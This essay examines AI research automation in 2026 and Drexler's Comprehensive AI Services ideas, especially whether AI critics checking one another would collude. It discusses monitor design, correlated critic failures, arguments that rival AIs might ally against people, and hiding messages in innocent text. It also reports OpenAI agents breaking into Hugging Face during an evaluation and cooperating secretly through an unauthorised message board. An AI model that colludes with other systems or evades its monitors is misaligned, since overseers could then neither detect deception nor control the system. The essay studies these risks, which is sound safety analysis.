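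Volume is a poor measure of progress. When the multiple was only eight, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI does either. One of the measures they propose instead is the share of research spending that goes to capital. Anthropic's filing contains a roughly similar measure: since April 2026, the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. That comparison covers the whole company rather than only research, though, and customer prices may not match what the use costs Anthropic.

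In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, based on a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL4 work rose from under 1% of the total in February to 26% in August. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

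In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of building an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

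Anthropic's experiments indicate that automation is strongest on tasks such as speeding up code. The company asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. The size of the gain depends on how slow the starting program was, so the result does not mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

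Another experiment gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

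Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This division of labour is close to Drexler's forecast that human work would shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and evaluating results.

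### Whether progress has become faster

Speeding up individual tasks need not speed up overall progress by the same amount. Anthropic has already run into this limit, which Amdahl's law describes. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, drove the acceleration, and people could have invented them without automated research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd examined a jump in Anthropic's scores in spring 2026. He suggested that the company might have caught up after lagging behind, or might have used an unusually large amount of computing power in that training round. He doubted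 that more productive researchers were the cause.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. In that version, the company also conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

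METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at the company. Its staff interviewed employees and saw scores for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

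The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a small news site, reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

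METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better.

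Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both numbers could be right, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work, with none on the rest, doubles the overall speed. But employees may instead be overestimating how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

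Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". METR's figure is still the best available, because METR saw the data and took no payment from Anthropic. It makes a real acceleration at one company likely, and a sustained doubling plausible but unproven. METR also judged from the same data that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration.

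The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### General-purpose agents as the researchers

These findings support Drexler's account of how progress speeds up. People choose the directions, AI systems take over more and more of the tasks, and each finished model helps to build the next. The company's research operation improves as a whole, but no running copy of Claude rewrites itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most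 important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

Drexler's expectation of "diverse, specialized AI tools" has fared worse. At Anthropic, a single family of general-purpose models now writes and reviews code, runs experiments, produces training data and automates evaluations, and its agents hand hours of work to other agents. The company also sells models from this family to the public, so its product is largely the same as the tool that builds it, which Drexler saw little reason to expect. General agents also won commercially, and Drexler revisited his model in 2023 in light of large language models.

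Most of the tasks are still limited by an instruction that somebody writes, and the work eventually stops. Drexler had hoped that the system's abilities would be limited too, but a general-purpose agent with a narrow assignment still has all its other skills.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a model is part of developing it, so the incident weakens the separation between fast research and the outside world. Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training because of the break-in.

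Anthropic monitors its AI agents in a way that resembles what Drexler described, on a very large scale. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A slower system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The agents can work at this speed without people approving each action only because software does nearly all of the checking.

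## Whether many AI systems can check one another without colluding

As Anthropic's agents become more capable, the software that checks them has to keep up, until one advanced AI system is judging another. The two might then collude. Drexler addressed this problem in section 20 of his report, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". In this literature, an oracle is a system that only answers questions.

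Superintelligent oracles could help with AI safety. A developer could ask one to design a safer system and ask others to look for faults in the design. Drexler described the familiar objection that nobody could trust a single oracle, because it might have acquired a goal of its own and might give deceptive answers to serve it. Under this objection, adding oracles would not help, because the critics would see that they stood to gain by covering for the designer. Collusion in this sense is cooperation among AI systems to deceive the people who use them to check one another.

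Drexler granted, for the sake of argument, that no single oracle is trustworthy, but claimed that people could still get honest answers from a properly arranged group of them. He assumed that developers could build systems able to answer questions at a superintelligent level, and that they could control what information reaches each system in training and in use. He took the second assumption to follow from the nature of digital systems.

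### The conditions for and against collusion

Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion easier and paired each with one that makes it harder. He then listed five design choices that tend to produce the conditions that make collusion harder, and that engineers would have reasons to make anyway.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Ordinary design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose competing answers |
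| A partial conspiracy is enough | The conspiracy fails unless it is complete | Use several critics, any one of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar systems, with shared histories and objectives | Diverse systems, some with opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics independent or adversarial objectives |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that all can see | Single decisions, mostly out of sight | Use fixed copies that keep no memory from one problem to the next |
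| Common knowledge of all these circumstances | No common knowledge of many of them | Give each system only the information that its task requires |

Suppose an AI system designs a flood barrier for a city and includes a weakness to exploit later. Ten critics examine the design, and each is rewarded for finding faults. The plan works only if all ten keep quiet about the weakness. The designer cannot reward or punish a critic afterwards, because each critic is a fresh copy that examines one design and remembers nothing. Critics also don't know how many others there are or what the others know. Price-fixing cartels tend to last longest in the opposite situation, when a few similar firms meet often and can see one another's prices. When Drexler revised the argument in 2022, he added a sixth pair to the list, free versus constrained communication.

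Adding systems makes collusion harder if a single honest one can stop the plan, but easier if a few colluding systems are enough to carry it out. A commenter on the 2022 version pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel can more easily find enough allies for a coup in a large circle. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Each is right about a different kind of conspiracy. Suppose each system has an independent 30% chance of joining. If the conspiracy needs every system, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time with five systems and almost never with twenty. If it needs any three, it succeeds 16% of the time with five systems and 96% of the time with twenty.

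Giving every critic that power means that more sound designs will face objections. If each of five critics wrongly objects to 10% of sound designs, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them objects to 41% of sound designs. Somebody then has to decide which objections are valid, and she may struggle if she doesn't understand the subject well. Requiring critics to point to a specific flaw that she can check would help a good deal.

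Drexler called his design choices practical and well motivated, but developers have adopted some of them more than others. They often run several models on a problem and use one to review another. But the long-running agents of 2026 keep notes and work for hours, rather than making a single decision without memory. Large language models are also trained on much of what people have written, so it is hard to keep out information about general circumstances, including the fact that people use AI systems to check one another.

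### Whether superintelligent systems would cooperate anyway

In a footnote, Drexler considered the worst case that other writers had described, in which a nearly isolated superintelligence infers from scraps of evidence that others like it exist, and its decision theory leads it to cooperate with them without any contact. Some decision theories do recommend this, because an agent that follows them treats its own choice as settling the choice of every agent that reasons the same way. Drexler answered that a system this clever would also infer that some of the others were unlike it, with different knowledge and with jobs as judges or competitors, and would conclude that joint deception was risky or infeasible.

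The disagreement turns on how well each system can predict the rest. Imagine that twenty systems have examined the same flawed design. A system that stays silent gains *G* if all the others do too, and loses *L* if one of them speaks up. If *p* is the probability that the other nineteen stay silent, silence pays when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *G* equals *L*, staying silent is better only when *p*, the chance that all the others stay silent, is more than one half. If each of the 19 others stays silent 90% of the time and they decide independently, *p* is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 14%, so it is better to speak. Each would have to stay silent more than 96% of the time for silence to be better. But if all twenty systems decide by the same reasoning, one that is inclined to stay silent can expect the others to do the same, however many there are.

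Paul Christiano discussed the problem before Drexler, in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). The post considers systems whose parts pursue different objectives, such as self-driving cars, in which engineers optimise vision, control and route planning separately and never define what it means to drive well. One objection was that the parts of a more advanced system might collude. Christiano replied that the argument for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions, which he could not assess until somebody stated them. Drexler quoted this reply with approval in 2019. When he posted the revised version on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, in 2022, he wrote that after seven years he had still seen no explicit argument.

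Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known proponents of the worst case, replied with what he called the standard argument. In it, twenty systems are much smarter than the people in charge, and all of them do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. He wrote that it is hubris to think people can arrange circumstances in which such systems will choose betrayal. Each system could simulate the range of minds the others might have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. He argued that people could not join the bargain because they cannot model the systems well enough. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post that discusses his views, describes the ideal bargain for the systems, in which they read each other's code, negotiate terms and adopt a shared utility function.

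Drexler's design would deny them a channel for reading that code. But *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, a post on the same forum, treats code inspection and exotic decision theory as plausible but unnecessary, because AI systems would have more ordinary reasons to ally.

One commenter on Drexler's post gave a reason why rival AI systems might collude. Suppose that two systems each value controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people switch both off, each gets 0. If they join forces against people and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, so they have a strong reason to ally despite being rivals. The reason disappears only if each counts the other's victory as a loss of 1, since the coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being off. Yudkowsky thought that giving two systems exactly opposite goals would take far more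 control than present methods allow. Another commenter thought it was easy, because it only means reversing the sign of a goal. This commenter also doubted that the AI systems would unite against humanity, since a system that is partly aligned with people has as much reason to ally with them as with its rivals.

The coin-toss example assumes systems with goals that extend into the distant future. A critic whose only aim is to find faults in one design has no use for half of the future, and Drexler's bounded tasks are supposed to produce critics like that. He could not rely on this answer, though, because section 20 is about systems that may have acquired larger goals by accident. For those systems, he argued that collusion would be uncertain, because each would have to gamble on others whose training, information and rewards it did not know.

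### What Drexler's argument proves

In a reply collected on the forum page *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler told Yudkowsky that people had dismissed promising approaches because they feared collusion, and that such a dismissal "calls for something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". Yudkowsky replied that nobody was going to produce a formal proof. He conceded that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would surely contain a defector, but said that what matters is which systems developers can reach with current training methods.

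Drexler's opponents claimed that all groups of superintelligent systems would collude. He claimed only that some would not, so describing one group that would collude does not refute him. Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, found this standard "somewhat unhelpful", because researchers have to choose which approaches to pursue and need to know how likely each is to work. Jermyn is right about the argument's limits. It refutes the claim that collusion is inevitable, but Drexler also writes in the section's heading that people can "readily" avoid collusion, and in its summary that the right conditions are "easy to implement". He does not establish either claim about difficulty by pointing out that a safe arrangement exists.

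Jermyn also had specific doubts:

- Copies of one model may see no reason to betray each other. He thought this kind of collusion was reasonably likely, and that nobody knew how to prevent it.
- Developers would put many models on the internet, because that is where the money is, and he doubted that anybody could restrict communication between them there.
- Language models learn from much the same text, so they share a great deal of knowledge.
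- He would have bet that one large model did better than a combination of smaller ones with diverse training.

Drexler accepted much of this. Copies always "collude" in the trivial sense that they give the same answer, deceptive or not, to the same input, so for some purposes he would count any number of them as a single source of information. To limit what copies can do together, he suggested that developers keep them from sharing new information, which some plans would require, and withhold a common clock so that they cannot time their actions. Developers can also restart a system from a saved state and probe it repeatedly in varied situations, so that a lie has to work every time. He thought the more important jobs call for systems that are not copies, such as designers and testers, or actors and auditors. He did not present these measures as a substitute for making individual systems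 more trustworthy, and thought the two efforts would help each other.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, doubted that the approach was as neglected as Drexler said. He wrote that many people had hoped to build something reliable out of diverse and flawed systems, and that "It often doesn't work". He was more worried that a very capable AI might behave perfectly until circumstances changed, with no earlier sign that even extremely capable observers could detect, however many there were. He concluded that AI critics, like people, would need tools for looking inside a model. Drexler agreed with nearly all of this. He added that systems with separate jobs have to send each other messages, which people can inspect, but he left open how to stop the systems from hiding information in innocent-looking text.

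One of Yudkowsky's objections was that AIs that "spy on each other" have to be good at thinking about deception from the start. He thought that if people had to build one dangerous system, the safest would think about a single engineering problem and never about minds, human or artificial, and an alarm would sound if it began to. Drexler's design accepts the risk he described. A critic needs some understanding of lying to look for lies, and that understanding makes it a better liar if it goes wrong.

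Yudkowsky was willing to believe that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but he asked what anybody would do with them that would stop a stronger system from destroying the world six months later. Drexler called this "the key question". He answered that such systems could excel at bounded work such as engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on defences, and that people should use them to build the physical basis of a world that is hard to attack. The defenders would move first and could gather enormous resources before an adversary existed. This answer assumes that people have enough time and that governments and companies agree to build the defences. Another commenter doubted there would be enough time, expecting less careful developers to train a single integrated system long before anybody could assemble the safer set of systems.

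One reader whom Drexler had persuaded still thought that the approach needed large ensembles and careful design. This reader expected that two systems debating each other would almost certainly collude as they approached superintelligence. Drexler reprinted his argument in his newsletter in 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, and has not withdrawn it.

### Critics that fail together by accident

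Critics can also fail together without intending to deceive, because they share weaknesses. This risk is easier to calculate than that of deliberate collusion, and researchers can already measure it in existing models.

Suppose five critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has a 40% chance of missing the deception. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

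Now suppose that the critics learned from similar data and share a flaw. In 20% of cases the flaw blinds all of them at once. In the remaining cases each misses the deception 25% of the time, independently. A test of any single critic gives the same result as before, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The group does far worse. With *s* for the share of cases in which the flaw operates, *m* for the miss rate otherwise and *n* for the number of critics,

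P(all miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ

For five critics this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵, or about 20%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent critics. Ten independent critics would let through about one deception in 10,000, while ten critics with the shared flaw would still let through one in five, and adding more critics would not lower that rate.

This can happen even if the critics are not nearly identical. In the example, the correlation between the failures of any two critics is only 0.375. A developer who tests them one at a time will not see the problem. Testing them in pairs will show that 25% of deceptions get past both critics, compared with 16% if the critics were independent, and that difference may not look alarming.

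The 20% is also an average over deceptions that nobody selected for difficulty. A proposer that knew the critics' blind spot could exploit it every time, and a proposer from the same family of models as the critics is more likely to share that blind spot or be able to guess it. Independence therefore matters to both parts of Drexler's argument, because it makes conspirators unsure of one another and lets honest critics catch what other critics miss.

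### How alike the models are

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar language models are by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. They adjusted for accuracy because two very good models will agree most of the time simply by being right. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer.

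Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time. Both would be wrong 4% of the time, and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they in fact agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is

(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

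The researchers then had some models grade others' answers, as developers routinely do when human graders are too slow or expensive. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models, which came from six developers and had between 135 million and 72 billion parameters. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. This is a reason to give less weight to Anthropic's test of research judgement, in which one Claude model graded another.

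Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong model gained more when the two models' knowledge differed. Their most worrying result for Drexler is that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This suggests that if a developer bought the five best critics on the market, those critics would increasingly miss the same errors.

The results are a limited guide to AI oversight because the models were answering exam questions, and none was trying to deceive anybody. Some of the similarity may come from the questions, since a badly worded one will mislead almost any model. The models also had much the same job, whereas Drexler wanted critics that differ in their objectives, information and training. Developers could create more of these differences than arise by accident in the market. Still, in 2019 he expected good engineering to produce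 diversity almost by default. The companies that build the leading models have mostly used similar methods on similar text, and their models have turned out more alike than he expected. Some later designs use mathematical proofs where Drexler relied on critics, partly because a proof does not depend on who checks it.

### Cooperation among supposedly isolated agents

There is less evidence about deliberate cooperation, but some came from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents in supposedly separate environments had cooperated for days through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt put their number at about 1,200. Drexler had listed a large number of actors first among the conditions that disrupt collusion, but it did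 not prevent collusion in this case.

Most of the conditions that favour collusion were present too. The agents came from one company and worked on the same evaluation, so they had similar histories and objectives. They acted over many rounds, and the board let them see what others were doing and know that others could see it too. The attack also did not need every agent to take part. One agent refused after concluding that another was acting maliciously, according to a passage from the report that a reader quoted on the forum LessWrong, but this did not stop the attack.

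None of these agents had the job of criticising the others, so the incident did not test the arrangement Drexler proposed. It is more relevant to his starting assumption that developers can control what information reaches each system, because OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments and they still found a way to talk to each other.

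## Whether services would lose out to agents

Drexler's arrangement of separate systems that check one another helps only if people keep building AI that way, and many of his first readers doubted that they would. A reader could accept that AI services would come first and be safer than a single agent, and still expect agents to do the same work better or more cheaply. Companies would then replace the services one by one and lose whatever safety the services had given them.

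### What the first readers accepted

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized Drexler's 210-page report in a LessWrong post with the same title (Shah, 2019). The summary, which drew 77 comments, was followed by a later account in which Shah wrote that he had read the report three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it. He still ranked it among the top twenty things produced by the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

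Shah agreed that services would arrive before any powerful unified agent. Engineers can usually get a system of parts with known jobs to work sooner, and with less computing power, than one large learned system. He also accepted that a collection of rational services need not behave like one rational agent, since game theory has many examples of rational individuals producing strange results together. But he expected a unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

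Richard Ngo separately reached a similar position. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he was broadly sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed people at everything. He suggested that a network trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as people do. If that happened across the professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way Bostrom feared. Ngo valued CAIS more as a research agenda than as a forecast, and worried that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally fuzzy notion of a service.

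Scott Alexander (2019), a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers outside the field, reviewed the report that August in *Book Review*. He explained the model with an analogy: evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately and did better at each. He wrote that the ideas now seemed "kind of common sense" to him, and it bothered him that none of them had occurred to him when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. The people he showed the review to told him that agents were still more likely than services. He came to no firm conclusion.

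### An older dispute about tools

The objection Alexander's friends raised predates the report by several years. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces it to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky thought its researchers had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool, which gives people information and lets them decide how to act on it. He argued that a tool should be the default picture of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool would not be trivial to build, and that developers would not obviously choose to build AGI that way.

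Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, made the fuller reply in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. An agent can act without waiting for a person, so it is worth more to its owner. It will also be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps it think. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives its data.

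Alexander had a related doubt about the report. People direct their attention even when they look at something, and they also decide which books to read and whose advice to seek. AI had so far solved hard problems without much of this. He wondered whether systems that could direct their own thinking would outperform others once problems became hard enough.

Drexler, unlike Karnofsky, allows a service to be an agent, such as a self-driving car. Gwern's argument about the value of acting therefore does not directly challenge CAIS, but his argument about thinking does. It implies that the best researcher, planner or designer will be a system that manages its own work over a long period, and such a system is hard to divide into bounded tasks.

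### The instability argument

The objections of Gwern, Ngo, Shah and Alexander fit together into one argument:

1. Many valuable tasks do not divide cleanly into parts.
2. If developers do divide them, and keep the parts and their connections simple enough for people to understand, the system performs worse.
3. Most tasks draw on the same abilities, so one system that reuses them is cheaper than many specialists.
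4. Competition pushes owners to remove people from decisions, because people are slow.
5. Somebody will eventually build the unified agent, even if most developers hold back, and it will overtake the services.

If all of this is true, a world of services will eventually become a world of agents, though Drexler could still be right that services come first.

Ngo summarised his objection as a dilemma between powerful services, which will be hard to make safe individually, and weak services, which will be hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Drexler would deny that power alone makes a service dangerous, and he offers a superintelligent translator as a counterexample. Shah came to think this answer was too hasty. Drexler's supporters had argued that a system must practise a skill to become good at it, so developers would notice it practising anything dangerous.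 But a system with the goal of engineering a pandemic could learn genetics from textbooks, and would not have to try and fail first.

Ngo's hardest case was the overseer, the service that combines all the others to carry out new tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world and great skill at planning, and it might have to run for as long as the longest project. Shah expected Drexler to answer that the overseer could also consist of bounded services, and Ngo had guessed the same. Shah and Ngo then agreed that the main question was how well a divided overseer would perform compared with an undivided one.

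### Dividing the work

Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that can't be divided among services. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the essay.

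Ngo claimed that people are not clever enough to work out the best division of labour inside a mind, so a system that learns its own internal structure will beat one whose structure people impose. He did not rule out that advanced AI would have parts. The brain has lobes, but nobody designed them to do jobs that people could describe, and nobody would call each one a service.

Experience in machine learning supported his argument. Engineers used to build speech recognisers from separate parts that identified sounds, matched them to words and chose likely sentences. In end-to-end training, one network learns the whole path from input to output, and every layer adjusts to improve the final result. Shah pointed out that computer vision and language processing had improved greatly after researchers switched to this method, and that robotics seemed to be following. Some critics later raised a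 similar objection to Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture.

Shah and Drexler exchanged emails about this, and Shah published parts of them with Drexler's permission. Drexler replied that end-to-end training works along one path at a time, whereas a broad set of tasks has a great many paths. He pictured services forming a wide network, in which a vision system, for example, serves cars, factories and hospitals. He expected parts with a clear focus to be easier to train and more reliable in new settings. He also thought that some subjects, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, have few direct links to each other, and that this would be true for any mind because it is a fact about the subjects.

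Shah agreed that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar situations. He doubted that subjects really lack links to one another, because researchers who move between fields often make contributions that specialists miss. He suspected that people divide large jobs into parts mainly because one brain can't hold enough.

Drexler also accepted that services could communicate through vectors that people can't read, and that developers could jointly train services that often worked together. This would recover much of the performance that Ngo and Shah expected services to lose. But it would weaken the safety case, which depended partly on people being able to inspect what the services sent each other. Shah said that the more closely the services worked together, the fewer of the report's safety benefits would remain.

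The dispute depends on whether checks between services prevent more errors than handoffs introduce. Suppose a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each step right 98% of the time. A single agent completes the whole job correctly 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the time. If each step instead goes to a separate service, with a check that catches and corrects four errors in five, each step fails only 0.4% of the time and the job succeeds 96% of the time. But if a service also fails to pass on something the next one needs in 3% of cases, the success rate drops to (0.996 × 0.97)¹⁰, or about 71%, which is worse than the single agent.

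Drexler thus needs checks that catch a lot and handovers that lose little. Neither he nor his critics had measurements of either in 2019.

### One system with many skills

People use mostly the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Ngo reasoned that if many services need similar abilities, building those abilities once and using them everywhere would be more efficient. A system that could learn a new task as quickly as a person does would be better still, because nobody would need to retrain it. Such a system, he wrote, would look like the AGI that safety researchers had worried about from the start.

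Alexander gave planning a defence against nuclear attack as an example of a task that clearly requires broad knowledge. Human planners have almost no past cases to learn from, so they rely on common sense, which they have because they understand thousands of other things. Drexler accepted that such work might require a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, reasons across subjects and learns as it goes, but he maintained that such a system could provide a service without being an agent.

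Drexler's main reply on cost was that no single service needs every ability. A self-driving car has no use for organic chemistry.

This is true, but it doesn't show that separate development is cheaper. Suppose a general model already exists and costs 1 cent per request to run. A specialist for one task costs $4 million to develop and 0.2 cents per request to run. It saves 0.8 cents per request, so its owner needs 500 million requests to recover the development cost. Specialists make sense for very common tasks, such as recognising faces in photographs, but the general model is far cheaper for the enormous number of tasks that people want done a few thousand times.

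Since the success of large language models, this has been much the strongest part of the instability argument. Their success has also nearly reversed Drexler's picture, in which a request went to a broader system only if no specialist could handle it. People now usually take an unfamiliar request straight to a general model, which attempts it from a written instruction with no further training. Developers build a specialist later if demand justifies it, often by adapting the general model.

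A model with broad skills is not necessarily dangerous, however. Drexler had argued that training an agent in rich, human-like environments could give it general skills without human-like goals, and that developers could then apply those skills to limited tasks. He added that such training would bring its own risks. The commercial success of general models settles the dispute about what is cheapest to build, but not the question of which goals, if any, such models acquire.

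### Who keeps the decisions

Ngo expected pressure for efficiency to push people out. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, her company has no reason to keep her. The separate services would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler told him he agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

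Alexander reported a related worry from Paul Christiano about what that goal would be. AI services may naturally be better at targets that are easy to measure, such as clicks and profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. An owner who hands over a company is therefore likely to set a measurable goal.

In section 27 of his report, Drexler argued that owners would have little reason to give up the last of their control, because strategic decisions leave time for a person to choose. He added that a leader who has already chosen good strategies can prepare for sudden emergencies by building a lot of flexibility into them. If something truly unforeseen happens, she can scan a short list of excellent options and go with her instinct. He thought that giving up that control would bring slight benefits and growing risks.

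How much human decisions slow work down depends mostly on how often people have to make them. An executive who spends a day on a three-month strategy uses about 1% of the time. If an agent needs a person's approval every ten minutes, and each approval takes two minutes, the work takes a fifth longer. If the person is asleep, the agent may have to wait until morning. Owners therefore have a strong reason to remove people from frequent small decisions and almost none to remove them from rare large ones.

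Practice in 2026 fits this division fairly well. Anthropic's agents work without a person approving each action, while people at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the direction of research. But it is hard to say how much control the person at the top keeps. In a discussion with Ngo, Shah compared that person to a driver using Google Maps, who nearly always follows the instructions but watches for closed roads. Ngo replied that this amounts to an AI doing as it likes while a person keeps a finger over the stop button. In a company run this way, the AI would have the role of today's chief executives, and people would have the role of the board of directors.

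Boards can dismiss an executive, but they depend on the executive for most of what they know. Drexler is probably right that leaders will formally keep the choice, because few people with power give it up voluntarily. His argument gives less reason to think they will understand what they are choosing.

### Whether somebody builds the agent anyway

In Section 12 of the report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler considered two reasons people thought AGI agents were unavoidable: that self-improving AI would more or less automatically become one, and that an AGI agent would be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. He answered both with his arguments about automated research and comprehensive services. He expected curiosity and old ambitions to lead some people to build open-ended, self-directed machines anyway. But he thought the stronger forces, military and economic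 competition, create demand for work done well and do not in themselves require such machines.

At the end of the same section, however, Drexler conceded that superintelligent services would make an AGI agent easier to build, and he thought it likely that somebody would build one "unless actively prevented". Alexander thought it natural to expect pressure to build the more effective agent, and wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. The reason seems to be that Drexler denied that the agent would be more effective, and relied on people's ambitions alone to explain why somebody would build it.

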